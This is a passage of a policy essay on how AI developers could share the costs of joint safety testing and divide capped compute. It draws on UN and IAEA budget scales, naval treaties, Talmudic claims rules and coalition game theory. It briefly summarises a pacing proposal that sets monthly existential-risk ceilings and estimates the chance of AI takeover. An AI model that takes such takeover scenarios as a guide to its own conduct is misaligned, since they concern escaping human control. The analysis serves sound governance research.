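The United Nations divides its regular budget mainly by ability to pay, with several adjustments to the simple proportional rule. The calculation starts from each country's national income, averaged over several years and adjusted for debt. A country whose income per head is below the world average gets a discount, which the UN General Assembly set at 80 percent of the shortfall for 2025–2027. A country with half the average income per head falls short by 50 percent, so its national income counts for 40 percent less, and an income of $100 billion enters the calculation as $60 billion. Richer countries make up the difference. No country pays less than 0.001 percent of the budget or more than 22 percent, and the least developed countries pay at most 0.01 percent each.

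The discount follows from ability to pay, whereas the ceiling lets the largest payer contribute less than its share of income would require. Members also have to settle technical questions that affect their bills, such as which exchange rates to use when comparing incomes in different currencies. The United Nations Committee on Contributions chose market rates for most countries but price-adjusted rates for Iran, Lebanon and Venezuela.

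The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a closer parallel to joint AI testing, because part of its budget pays for safeguards, the inspections that check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) puts safeguards at about €172 million of a €439 million budget for 2026, counting a dollar as a euro. The agency takes the UN rates and adjusts them for its slightly different membership. It sets the largest payer's base rate at 25 percent, leaves 21 countries at the 0.001 percent minimum, and multiplies everyone else's UN rate by

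(100 – 25 – 0.021) / (99.965 – 22 – 0.021) = 74.979 / 77.944 ≈ 0.962

A country that pays 5 percent of the UN budget thus has an IAEA base rate of about 4.8 percent.

The agency long gave poorer members further relief, called shielding, on safeguards costs. The IAEA's *Revised Arrangements for the Assessment of Members' Contributions*, adopted in 1995, set a shielded member's share at half its base rate. To qualify, a country needed an income per head below one third of the average for the fifteen richest members, and it could not be among the ten members with the highest base rates. The other members covered the balance in proportion to their own base rates. If the shielded members' base rates add up to 20 percent, they pay 10 percent of the cost, and each of the other members pays 90/80, or 1.125, times its base rate.

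The same approach would work in the testing example. If Small is shielded, then under the revenue rule Small pays $6.75 million, Middle pays $42.75 million and Large pays $85.5 million, and all three still gain.

Shielding proved slow to remove. Members agreed in the IAEA's *The Financing of Safeguards* (2000) to end it over 7, 12, 17 or 25 years, depending on how poor a country was. In 2026 the least developed countries still pay 88 percent of their base rates for safeguards. AI developers that give a start-up a discount might want to write the discount's end date into the first agreement.

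A formula for shares also leaves the size of the budget open, which can give a large payer control over how money is spent. Carlson and Tilemann (2026) describe how governments held the IAEA to "zero nominal growth", which meant real cuts every year, while its inspection work grew. Governments that considered a particular programme vital then paid for it voluntarily, outside the regular budget. The United States has long been a major voluntary contributor, and China has become a significant one. Such donors pay more than their formal shares but choose what the extra money buys. If AI developers agreed on shares for a common evaluation fund and then kept the fund small, the richest could decide which tests took place by paying for them voluntarily.

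Shea (2006), in *Financing IAEA Verification of the NPT*, proposed a different measure among other options. Every state would add a surcharge to nuclear power, set at the same fixed percentage of some price. He estimated that 1 percent would raise $700 million a year from the United States alone, when the IAEA was spending about $120 million a year on verification. The money would come from the industry that needs inspecting, and the amount would keep up with inflation without new negotiations. Shea thought the surcharge might fit best into a new legal framework, since the IAEA's statute would need revision. The AI equivalent would be a levy on model sales or on compute.

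### Responsibility and ability in climate treaties

The UN climate convention of 1992 commits all parties to protect the climate "in accordance with their common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Countries that industrialised early had caused more of the problem and could better afford to deal with it, so the convention says that developed countries should take the lead. It gives no formula for combining the two measures, responsibility and capability.

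The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied the principle by dividing countries into two groups. Industrialised countries accepted limits on their emissions, mostly stated as percentages of their 1990 level, and developing countries accepted none. The choice of baseline greatly favoured Russia, whose limit was its full 1990 level. Its industry had shrunk so much after the Soviet collapse that it could meet the limit without cutting emissions. The United States never ratified the protocol. Critics argued that developing countries would gain an unfair economic advantage, while developing countries replied that their emissions were for survival and those of the rich were for luxury. In 2012 Todd Stern, then the US climate envoy, said that two fixed categories of country no longer made sense. The Paris Agreement of 2015 let each country set its own contribution, so countries did not have to agree on a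 formula.

For a while, mostly the same countries ranked high on both climate measures, but different AI developers may rank high on each. In the testing example, Small has 10 percent of the revenue and causes 40 percent of the risk. If the parties average the two measures, giving risk a weight of *w* and revenue a weight of 1 – *w*, Small's share is 10 + 30*w* percent. Since Small will pay no more than 20/135 of the cost, about 14.8 percent, it refuses whenever *w* is above roughly 0.16. With equal weights it would owe $33.75 million. Even if all three developers endorsed "differentiated responsibilities," Small would take part only within a narrow range of weights.

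In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues describe a similar tension between states. They want broad cooperation on safety that does not dilute the accountability of the leading developers and states, but warn that safety requirements should not unduly constrain the use of AI against poverty. They don't recommend a formula. A country that mainly uses models built elsewhere has a strong claim to relief on both measures, because it has less money and causes less of the frontier risk. A poorly funded developer of dangerous models can claim relief only because it has less money.

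### Battleships and the quarrel over the baseline

In November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened a naval conference in Washington with a plan to stop building capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) and scrap many existing ones. The United States, Britain and Japan would then keep fleets in the ratio 5:5:3. The 1922 treaty set eventual limits of 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

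In a telegram published as the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, Hughes wrote that his government had based the ratio on existing naval strength rather than selecting one for Japan. He included the work already done on unfinished ships. A half-built ship counted as half its size, according to a November 1921 newspaper report held by the National Library of New Zealand. Hughes said that on this basis the ratio was nearer 10 to 5 than 10 to 6, so Japan was getting generous terms.

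Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, argued from need instead. He wanted somewhat more than 60 percent of the larger navies' tonnage because of Japan's geographical position, and Japan's naval planners wanted 70. Hughes replied that basing the ratio on national needs would restart the building race. The two sides also disagreed about whether to count unfinished ships. The United States had a large construction programme under way, and according to the US State Department, Hughes insisted that the work already done was part of his country's strength.

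Invented figures show how much depended on this. Suppose the United States has 100 units of finished ships and 80 under construction, and Japan has 70 finished and 20 under construction. The unfinished ships are half built.

| What counts | United States | Japan | Japan's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished ships only | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Finished ships and work done | 140 | 80 | 57% |
| Finished ships and full plans | 180 | 90 | 50% |

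All three baselines describe the same two navies. The Americans also probably did not choose theirs only because it was accurate. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, Japan's navy calculated that it needed at least 70 percent of its opponent's strength to win a war in the western Pacific. The US navy had reached much the same conclusion, which is why the American delegation sought to hold Japan to 60 percent.

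Using tonnage as the measure also caused trouble. Under the American plan, Japan would have scrapped the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Japanese newspapers said was already in commission, but Japan kept it. In an official statement reported in the National Library of New Zealand's *Smaller Navies*, Hughes said that the difference in tonnage was small but the difference in efficiency was considerable, since Japan would now have two ships of the latest design. The United States therefore completed two nearly finished ships and scrapped two older ones. Tonnage remained the official measure, but the negotiators had to adjust for differences in efficiency.

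Katō accepted 60 percent for the sake of Japan's finances and its relations with the United States, over the protests of officers in his delegation. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* recounts that, at his request, the powers agreed in return not to build new fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands, which made it harder for the American fleet to fight near Japan. One naval critic, in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), called the argument over 60 or 70 percent a cloud of dust that hid Japan's real objective. That probably understates how much Japanese officers cared about the ratio, but the critic was right that a fleet 60 percent as large as its rival may be worth more near home than far away.

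The ratio held for more than a decade without a central body to enforce it. The powers competed in cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit, until a second treaty in 1930 limited them too. Japan also invested in naval aircraft. A "Fleet Faction" within its navy opposed the ratio and wanted parity with the United States and Britain. In December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the 1922 treaty, which ended two years later. Resentment of the ratio contributed to the withdrawal, as did Japan's expansion in China and the growing power of its military, so the withdrawal doesn't prove that a different ratio would have lasted.

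### Is an equal percentage cut neutral?

Suppose two navies with 100 and 60 ships each cut their fleets by half, to 50 and 30. The smaller navy still has 60 percent of the larger one's strength, but the gap between them has fallen from 40 ships to 20, so whether it has gained depends on whether the ratio or the gap matters. If it needs 40 ships to guard its own coast, however, it can no longer do so, while the larger navy may have ships to spare.

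A navy that needs 70 percent of its rival's ships to win also loses by accepting a permanent 60 percent, even if it has 60 percent now, because it gives up the chance to catch up. That difference can matter a good deal in battle. In a model that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916, the fighting strength of a force that can concentrate its fire grows with the square of its numbers. If the ships are of equal quality, a fleet with 60 percent of its rival's ships has 36 percent of its strength, and one with 70 percent has 49 percent.

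Comparing the cut with no agreement can lead to the opposite conclusion. If the United States would otherwise have finished its ships and pushed Japan down to 50 percent, a freeze at 60 percent helped Japan. The cut therefore looked unfair compared with the ratio Japan wanted, but favourable compared with what it might have got without a treaty. This helps to explain how Katō could sign while the Fleet Faction objected.

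Equal slowdowns raise the same issue for AI developers, and they can also lengthen the leader's lead in time. Suppose that Large has 100 units of compute, Middle has 60, and both double their compute every year. Middle reaches Large's present level in about 9 months. Now suppose a pacing agreement halves both growth rates, so that each developer's compute doubles every two years. Middle still has 60 percent as much compute as Large, but it now needs about 18 months to reach Large's present level. If customers or governments care mainly about who reaches a capability first and how long that developer has it before others do, the agreement has doubled Large's lead. An equal delay for each developer, like the 15 days in the safety-tax example, would leave that lead unchanged. Middle should therefore prefer equal delays to equal cuts in growth, and Large may well prefer the reverse.

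### Applying the precedents to AI

The naval negotiators could count hulls, and the UN can use national accounts that governments already compile for other purposes. AI developers have no measure as good. Outsiders can't easily see how a developer uses its chips, and two developers with the same compute may build very different models because one has better algorithms or data. Hughes's problem with the *Mutsu* would therefore be worse with a compute ratio. A limit on compute alone would also move competition into algorithms, much as the limit on battleships moved it into cruisers and aircraft. The limit might still be worthwhile if algorithmic progress were slower or safer, but the parties would have to check whether it is.

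The choice of baseline carries over more directly. Planned compute is a poor baseline, because a developer that expects a percentage cut can inflate its plans without buying any chips. Compute already in use is harder to fake. Hughes counted work done on a ship and ignored the drawings for the same reason. However, this baseline rewards a developer for buying chips just before the talks. Under a one-third cut, 30 extra units in the baseline leave it with 20 extra units of permitted use. The parties could prevent this by measuring compute at a date before anyone expected an agreement, although that would penalise a developer that had grown since then for ordinary commercial reasons.

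The UN's three-year scale would also be too slow for AI. National incomes usually change by a few percent a year, but a developer's revenue can double in that time. Suppose the three developers fix their shares by revenue at 60, 30 and 10, and Small's revenue then triples while the others' stays the same. Recalculating would raise Small's share to 25 percent of the bill, or $33.75 million. Small would refuse to pay that much if the programme's value to it had not also risen. But if the old shares stayed in force, Large and Middle would be subsidising a fast-growing rival. Updating the shares annually and capping each party's payment at its benefit would avoid the refusal, but the parties would again have to ask each developer what the programme is worth to it.

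## Dividing a limited allowance: claims and priority

Large, Middle and Small plan to use 100, 60 and 20 units of compute, a total of 180, but the ceiling is 120. Economists call this a claims problem because the parties' claims add up to more than the amount available. The textbook case is a bankrupt firm that owes its creditors more than its assets are worth. A claims rule determines each party's award from the available amount and the list of claims. The awards must add up to the whole amount, and no party's award may be negative or exceed its claim.

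These conditions still allow many divisions for the developers to argue over. Large is guaranteed at least 40 units, because that much remains even if Middle and Small receive their full claims, and it could get as many as 100. Middle could get anything from 0 to 60 units and Small anything from 0 to 20.

### An old puzzle about three widows

Game theorists came to claims problems through Jewish law. *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud* (O'Neill, 1980) studies how to divide an estate among heirs whose bequests add up to more than the estate. *Minimal overlap rules for bankruptcy* (Hendrickx, Borm and colleagues, 2005) calls the version O'Neill published in 1982 the seminal paper on the subject.

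The Talmud, an ancient compilation of Jewish law, also discusses a man who dies owing his three wives 100, 200 and 300 zuz (silver coins). If he leaves 100, each wife gets a third. If he leaves 300, they get 50, 100 and 150, in proportion to their claims. If he leaves 200, they get 50, 75 and 75, which is neither equal nor proportional. One modern scholar suspected a copying error in these figures.

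*Game theoretic analysis of a bankruptcy problem from the Talmud* (Aumann and Maschler, 1985) shows that a single rule produces all three divisions. The rule comes from another Talmudic case, where one person claims a whole garment and another claims half of it. The second person concedes the half they don't claim, and the two split the contested half equally, so the first gets three quarters and the second gets one quarter. Only one rule for larger groups makes every pair of claimants divide their combined award this way. It gives the same divisions as the nucleolus, a game-theoretic solution that makes the worst-treated group's complaint as small as possible. As *Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud* points out, David Schmeidler did not invent the nucleolus until 1969, so the rabbis must have had another reason for their figures.

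### Seven ways to divide 120 units

The table applies the Talmud rule and six other rules to the compute example. Its last column shows what Large would get if it announced a plan for 200 units instead of 100.

| Rule | Large | Middle | Small | Large, if it announces 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 66.7 | 40 | 13.3 | 85.7 |
| Constrained equal awards | 50 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Constrained equal losses | 80 | 40 | 0 | 120 |
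| Talmud | 75 | 35 | 10 | 80 |
| Largest claim first | 100 | 20 | 0 | 120 |
| Smallest claim first | 40 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Average of all orders | 73.3 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 80 |

The *proportional* rule gives every developer two thirds of the amount it planned. A developer might defend the rule by arguing that plans reflect what customers and investors want.

*Constrained equal awards* gives each developer the same amount, but never more than it claimed. Small claims only 20 units and gets them all, so the other two split the remaining 100. The principle is equal access to a scarce resource. Small developers would argue for it, as would countries that fear a few large companies will lock them out of AI.

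*Constrained equal losses* makes everyone give up the same amount, except that nobody's award falls below zero. The three must cut 60 units between them, so each gives up 20, which is a fifth of Large's plan and all of Small's. Large could defend the rule on the grounds that some training runs are useless below a certain size, so a developer needing 80 units for one run might get little out of 50. Both rules are equal in some sense, but Large gets 30 units more when the cut is shared equally than when the compute is. Large's negotiator therefore gains a lot by getting the others to discuss how to divide the cut rather than the compute.

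The *Talmud* rule avoids that problem. When the allowance exceeds half of the total claims, as it does here, everyone first receives half their claim: 50, 30 and 10 units. The remaining 30 units are then divided to equalise losses as far as possible without taking back anyone's half. Large and Middle each end up 25 units short of their plans, and Small ends up 10 units short. Like the proportional rule, the *Talmud* rule gives the same result whether the parties apply it to the 120-unit allowance or the 60-unit cut.

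*The Talmudic Algorithm* describes a further property, consistency, which means that if some of the parties pool what they received and divide it again by the same rule, each gets the same amount as before. Large and Middle, for example, have 110 units between them. Middle wants only 60, so it concedes 50 to Large, and Large wants only 100, so it concedes 10 to Middle. They split the contested 50 equally, which again gives Large 75 and Middle 35. Any two developers who accept the garment principle therefore have no reason to reopen the division between themselves.

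If the ceiling fell to 60 units, the Talmud rule would give Large and Middle 25 each and Small 10. No developer would get more than half its claim, and within that limit the awards would be as equal as possible. Large would lose 50 units compared with the higher ceiling, Middle 10 and Small none, so a developer that accepted the rule under a mild ceiling might regret it if the ceiling fell sharply.

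The last three rules rank the developers. Serving the largest claim first concentrates frontier work in one place, where inspectors could watch it more easily. Serving the smallest first lets as many developers as possible carry out their plans in full. If nobody can justify one order over another, the parties can average the awards under all six possible orders, a method that goes back to O'Neill.

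Small gets its full 20 units under both equal awards and smallest-first, while Middle prefers smallest-first. Large would presumably not agree to a vote on the rule, because the two smaller developers could impose smallest-first and leave it with 40 units, the least that any rule could give it.

### Inflated claims

All these rules take the claims as given, but a developer can inflate its claim by announcing larger plans. If Large doubles its claim to 200 units, the claims add up to 280, and the proportional rule gives it 200/280 of the allowance, or 85.7 units. Middle drops to 25.7 and Small to 8.6. The other two can restore the original shares by doubling their own claims, but the stated plans are then a poor guide to what anyone intends. Constrained equal losses is even easier to exploit, since the same announcement gives Large the entire allowance.

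Large has no reason to exaggerate its claim under constrained equal awards, because its award of 50 is already below its true claim. But if developers may sell unused allowances, Small can claim and receive 40 units, then sell half of them. Large could also split into two companies that claim 50 units each. Each would get 33.3 units, so Large's owners would have 66.7 instead of 50, whereas splitting a claim gains nothing under the proportional rule.

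A simple safeguard is to cap each claim at the total allowance, since nobody could use 200 units under a ceiling of 120. Large's claim then counts as 120, and the proportional rule gives Large 72 units. The parties could also base claims on audited past use instead of plans, but this has the same drawbacks that the naval negotiators met when they chose a baseline.

A rule based on claims can reward the wrong behaviour even when the claims are honest. IFP, a US think tank, has proposed that policies on automated AI research should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries. Suppose Middle had planned to use 90 units but, before anyone discussed a ceiling, scaled back to 60 for safety reasons. The proportional rule would have given it 51.4 units under the old plan but gives it 40 under the new one, so Middle loses 11.4 units by being cautious. A rule based on past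 use would have the same fault. To correct it, the parties would have to credit developers for restraint, which would give every developer a reason to invent plans it had abandoned.

### Why people respect claims that nobody can meet

Laboratory evidence suggests that a developer might find it hard to dismiss the others' claims altogether, even though a plan is not a contract. In *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, Gächter and Riedl (2003) paired 90 students in Vienna to play the two department heads of an imaginary firm. Whoever did better in a general knowledge quiz earned a claim to a salary of 1,660 points, and the other earned a claim to 830. The players then rolled dice, with an 11/12 chance that the salary budget would shrink from 2,490 points to 2,050. If it shrank, the pair had 15 minutes to agree on a division. If they failed to agree, each received only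 a fee for turning up.

The old claims no longer had any force, and the two players had identical bargaining positions. In similar experiments without claims, nearly everyone splits the money equally, but here only 11 percent of the agreements were equal splits. The quiz winners got 60.5 percent on average, and the most common agreement gave them about 67 percent, the proportional share. The losers largely accepted this. Before bargaining, each player privately stated what share a neutral arbitrator would consider fair for the winner. The losers' answers averaged 61.6 percent and the winners' averaged 64.0 percent.

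The experiment doesn't clearly favour one claims rule. With these claims, constrained equal awards would give the winner 59.5 percent, while constrained equal losses and the Talmud rule would both give 70.2 percent. The average agreement is closest to constrained equal awards, but it probably mixes several ideas of fairness, since many pairs chose the proportional split.

Pairs whose fairness judgements conflicted took 737 seconds on average to settle, compared with 435 seconds for pairs whose judgements were compatible. Seven of the 45 pairs never agreed, too few to show that conflicting judgements directly caused the failures.

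The students earned their claims in a test that both sides took, whereas an AI developer writes its own plan, so rivals may feel less obliged to respect it. Rivals might respect a finished data centre more than an announced one. The students also bargained over small stakes, about €12.50 each including the fee. Still, the results suggest that a company that publishes its compute plans before the talks begin may come to feel entitled to the compute in them.

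### What a priority order does

A priority order ranks the claims, and each is met in full before the next gets anything. The parties then have to decide only which claim comes first, not whether one deserves twice as much as another. Bankruptcy law partly works this way. It puts secured lenders, who have a right to particular assets, ahead of ordinary creditors. Ordinary creditors accept this partly because they knew about it when they lent and could charge more interest for the risk. There is no comparable order for the creditors of governments that default.

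Developers at the back of a new queue for compute would have had neither that warning nor that compensation. An order is therefore easier to accept before the parties know their places in it, but early agreement may not last. Gächter and Riedl ran a control experiment in which another 22 pairs judged fairness before taking the quiz. The eventual winners and losers gave almost the same answers, judging about 62 percent to be a fair share for the winner. But a player's answer no longer predicted how that player then bargained. The sample is small, but the result gives some reason to write an order down and make it binding before anyone knows who will benefit.

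AI developers would probably find it easier to rank uses of compute than to rank each other. One possible order is safety research, then serving customers, then capability research, which makes models more powerful. Safety research would come first because it protects everyone, and customers would come second because they already depend on existing models. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) similarly favours moving resources away from the riskiest research and towards making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. It does not rank those two uses against each other.

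A ranking of uses still favours some developers over others. Suppose Large plans to spend 70 of its 100 units on safety and customers, Middle 30 of its 60, and Small, which has no product yet, none of its 20. These protected uses take 100 units of the allowance, leaving 20 for the 80 units of capability research the developers had planned, so each gets a quarter of what it wanted for research. In total, Large gets 77.5 units, Middle 37.5 and Small 5. Small would have had 13.3 under the plain proportional rule. The ranking therefore protects established companies from a newcomer, even though it isn't based on size. It also needs the proportional rule, or some other claims rule, to divide what is left for the lowest-ranked use.

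Under a priority order, developers would also relabel their work, because the label would determine whether a project gets all the compute they requested or only the leftovers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that safety research is hard to tell from capability research and that genuine safety work can advance capabilities.

Sometimes no consistent order of priority exists. O'Neill (2014), in *Networks of Rights in Conflict*, analyses a Talmudic problem in which each right overrides another, so the difficulty comes from the pattern of the rights and not their size. AI developers could easily end up with the same problem. For example, their agreement might put safety tests ahead of customers, while a national law puts defence work ahead of safety tests and an existing contract guarantees a hospital its service ahead of any later defence order.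 Because the hospital is itself a customer, each of the three uses would have to give way to another.

### Compute floors and a risk ceiling

The most detailed recent proposal for such an allowance is *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. It offers four options. Two limit how much capability research or risk each company may take on. A third is a temporary pause, and the fourth would let companies automate AI research only with older models, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier.

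One option requires each company to devote minimum shares of its compute to certain uses. For example, a company might have to use at least 70 percent to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for capability research. If the three developers had all their planned compute, they could spend 5, 3 and 1 units on capability research. This is a proportional rule in which each company's claim is its actual compute. A company can raise its allowance only by acquiring chips, and it would need 20 more units of compute for each additional unit of capability research.

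The floors limit a ratio, so if all three developers doubled their compute, their capability research could double too. The initial cut would still be large. Gan's reference laboratory uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, and in his main scenario the pace of research rises with the square root of that compute. Cutting the share to 5 percent would reduce the pace to about 32 percent of its former level, other things being equal.

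A uniform floor is also harder to meet for a company with few customers. If Small could find customers for only 7 of its 20 units, it would have to give up half its compute to reach the 70 percent floor, and its capability research would shrink from 1 unit to 0.5.

To discourage relabelling, AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that did capability research under the safety label would pay for all the compute and share the findings with its competitors. But if too much openness is required, companies might keep their best methods out of the safety work to avoid leaking them. The group therefore suggests starting with a safety floor of about 5 percent and raising it once the system works. Auditors with extensive access would check the compute shares. Companies would also have to agree not to train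 on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside, since otherwise they could disguise research as customer service.

The other option would limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that each company's work causes an existential catastrophe, and the government would require every company to stay below a limit, such as 1 percent a month. AI Futures Project derives that figure from a scenario with three companies, in which a full-speed race carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover and regulation reduces that chance to about 40 percent. If the monthly risks are independent, three companies at 1 percent each would reach a combined risk of 40 percent in about 17 months. The group acknowledges that this limit is far higher than aviation regulators allow.

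An identical limit for every company resembles constrained equal awards. Suppose, with invented figures, that the unrestricted plans of Large, Middle and Small would create monthly risks of 2, 1 and 2 percent, and that the parties will tolerate 3 percent in total. A limit of 1 percent each makes Large and Small halve their risk and requires no change from Middle. A proportional division would allow them 1.2, 0.6 and 1.2 percent, so the two more dangerous developers would get larger allowances and the safest would have to cut back too. Few people would defend a claim to impose risk as they would defend a claim to compute, so proportionality has much less appeal here.

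A limit per company doesn't cap the total, however. If a fourth developer entered with its own 1 percent limit, the combined risk could rise to about 4 percent. To keep it at 3 percent, the regulator would have to cut each developer's limit to 0.75 percent, and the existing developers might reasonably ask why a newcomer's claim should rank equally with theirs.

AI Futures Project considers a well-run risk ceiling the better system, because it slows companies only where slowing makes them safer. But companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use a subjective assessment to punish a company it disliked. A percentage of compute applies to every company alike, and secret exceptions are easier to detect. Developers that don't trust each other or the regulator may therefore be better off with the percentage, even though it matches the allowance to the danger less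 closely.

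## Which divisions survive when parties can leave

A limit on compute or a share of the costs binds only the developers that accept it. A developer that dislikes its terms can leave, alone or with others who think they could do better together. Whether they benefit from leaving depends on what they lose. The organisers of a testing programme could withhold the results from them, but nobody can stop them from benefiting when other developers have fewer accidents.

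### When non-payers get nothing

Suppose the results are the programme's only benefit and the testers share them only with developers that pay. Game theorists call any group of parties that might act together, or even a single party, a coalition. The *core* is the set of divisions that no coalition could improve on for its members by acting on its own.

The core for the joint testing programme depends on what each coalition could gain. No developer would run the programme alone, and Middle and Small wouldn't run it together. Large and Small wouldn't either, because it costs $135 million and their combined value for it is only $120 million. Large and Middle together value it at $160 million, so they would gain $25 million. All three together would gain $45 million.

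A division is therefore in the core if no developer pays more than its benefit and Large and Middle together keep at least $25 million of the gain. Small can then gain at most $20 million, so the others never pay it to join. Small pays $0 to $20 million, Middle pays $15 million to $60 million, and Large pays $55 million to $100 million.

Most of the divisions considered so far lie within these limits. Equal shares and payment by risk caused do not, because Small would pay more than its benefit. The equal-weight Nash formula can also fall outside them when it has Large and Middle pay Small to take part. If Small valued the programme at only $10 million, for example, Large and Middle would gain about $23.3 million between them under the formula, but they could gain $25 million by leaving Small out.

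The core also limits how much some members can subsidise others. *Better Together* (Donahue and Barocas, 2021) studies this limit in insurance, where a larger pool needs a smaller safety margin per customer. Low-risk customers can therefore sometimes gain from sharing a pool with high-risk ones, even when everybody pays the same price. Donahue and Barocas derive the largest subsidy that low-risk customers would accept before leaving. In the testing example, the most that Large and Middle would accept is giving Small a free place.

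Sometimes no division is stable. Suppose any two of three similar developers would gain a total of $30 million by testing together, but all three would gain a total of only $36 million, because a third member makes leaks more likely. Each pair will stay only if its combined share is at least $30 million. Those three minimums add up to $90 million and count each developer twice, so the group would need at least $45 million. It has only $36 million, so under any split some pair would do better by dropping the third developer.

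When the core contains many divisions, the parties still need a way to choose one. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a method that gives each developer its *Shapley value*. This is the gain the developer adds when it joins the group, averaged over every order in which the developers could join one at a time.

| Order of joining | Large adds | Middle adds | Small adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, Middle, Small | $0 | $25m | $20m |
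| Large, Small, Middle | $0 | $45m | $0 |
| Middle, Large, Small | $25m | $0 | $20m |
| Middle, Small, Large | $45m | $0 | $0 |
| Small, Large, Middle | $0 | $45m | $0 |
| Small, Middle, Large | $45m | $0 | $0 |
| Average | $19.2m | $19.2m | $6.7m |

Subtracting these gains from each developer's benefit gives payments of about $80.8 million for Large, $40.8 million for Middle and $13.3 million for Small. Large values the programme much more than Middle does, but they gain the same amount because neither can fund it without the other. Small adds value only when it arrives last.

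The case for the Shapley value as a fair division is that it is the only way to divide the whole gain that has three properties: parties that always add the same amount receive the same amount, a party that never adds anything receives nothing, and dividing the gains from two projects separately gives each party the same total as dividing them together.

Fairness in this sense doesn't guarantee stability. According to Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan's *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (2022), the Shapley value lies in the core if each new party adds more value the larger the coalition already is. A programme with a fixed cost always meets this condition, so Large, Middle and Small could use the Shapley payments and none of them would have a reason to leave.

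Using them in practice would be harder. Ten developers can form 1,023 coalitions, and someone would have to estimate what each could gain. The developers would supply much of the information and would know how their answers affected their bills.

### When everyone benefits anyway

Now suppose, as in the original example, that all three developers benefit from the programme no matter who pays. Large and Middle would still run it without Small, paying $87.5 million and $47.5 million if they split their gain equally. Small would benefit without paying, so it has no reason to accept any division that makes it contribute.

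Middle can't do the same, because Large and Small would cancel the programme if it refused to pay.

| Arrangement | Large pays | Middle pays | Small pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must sign, equal weights | $85m | $45m | $5m |
| Non-payers excluded, Shapley value | $80.8m | $40.8m | $13.3m |
| Non-payers benefit, Large and Middle split their gain equally | $87.5m | $47.5m | $0 |

Because the others can do without Small, it pays more if they can withhold the test results from it and less if they can't. Before arguing about bargaining weights or revenue shares, a negotiator for Small would therefore want to know whether the testers intend to publish their results.

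Large and Middle could try to make Small indispensable by announcing that the programme will go ahead only if all three contribute. But if Small still refused, they would have to either cancel a programme worth $25 million more to them than it costs or go back on their announcement. Small can guess that they would go ahead without it. The same threat against Middle is believable because Large and Small would cancel if Middle refused.

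Small would have to pay if the programme were more expensive. At a cost of $165 million, Large and Middle could not fund it profitably without Small, so Small would have to contribute at least $5 million. All three developers would then pay, although their joint gain would fall from $45 million to $15 million.

### Why large allies overpay

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) uses similar reasoning to explain why the United States and other large members of NATO paid so much of the cost of common defence. In its model, each ally buys defence until another unit would cost more than it is worth to that ally, ignoring the unit's value to the other allies.

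The model's example has two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Suppose, with invented figures, that each unit of defence costs $9 million. The first is worth $19 million to Big Atlantis, and each further unit is worth $1 million less. Little Atlantis values every unit half as much. Big Atlantis buys 11 units, since the eleventh is worth what it costs. Little Atlantis would have bought two units on its own, but with 11 already bought, a twelfth is worth only $4 million to it, so it buys none. Big Atlantis gets two thirds of the benefit and pays the whole $99 million.

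The alliance also ends up with too little defence. The twelfth unit would be worth $12 million to the two countries together, and they would gain by buying up to 14 units. If Big Atlantis paid $6 million of each unit's cost and Little Atlantis $3 million, each country would want exactly 14. Olson and Zeckhauser therefore recommended that allies share the cost of each additional unit in proportion to how much each benefits from it, instead of appealing to the smaller allies' sense of fairness.

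In practice, small allies do spend something on defence. Olson and Zeckhauser note that free protection acts like extra income, and a country may spend some of that income on more defence, or all of it in an all-out war. Britain kept up its own war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American forces grew.

The model still predicts that large allies will spend a higher share of their income on defence. Among 14 NATO members in 1964, the rank correlation between national income and that share was 0.49, where 1 would mean that a country with a larger economy always spent a larger share. A correlation this strong would seldom arise by chance, but there were exceptions. Portugal, for example, had the second-smallest economy and the second-highest share, 7.7 percent, partly because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola.

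NATO also built shared pipelines and supply depots, and its members paid negotiated percentages of the cost. By Olson and Zeckhauser's figures for 1960, the United States had about 63 percent of the members' combined income and 74 percent of their military spending, but paid only 37 percent of these infrastructure costs. The contrast supports their recommendation, but it isn't a clean test because the facilities were in continental Europe and eventually became the property of their host countries.

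Later critics questioned whether large allies were overpaying. E-IR, an international relations website, lists three objections: a large ally's spending can give it influence over the others, its arms industry may profit, and it can use its forces for its own purposes. European governments also pointed out that much American defence spending served interests outside Europe. Economists responded with models in which the same spending produces both shared and private benefits.

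Safety work by AI developers produces both shared and private benefits. A developer that tests its model thoroughly may reduce the risk for everyone, but it may also find faults that would have annoyed its customers. If the private benefit is large enough, even a small developer will test without a cost-sharing agreement. Developers have more reason to free-ride on work that nobody can sell, such as basic research on how to evaluate dangerous models.

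Small members may also bargain well. Olson and Zeckhauser give two reasons, which they credit to the political scientist Klaus Knorr. A large ally loses more by carrying out a threat to withhold its contribution, since it values the shared good more. It also has less to gain from bargaining, because even a generous contribution from a small ally adds little. The large ally's position is weaker still if it signs a treaty promising to defend the others before the allies have agreed on who pays.

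### Treaties without an enforcer

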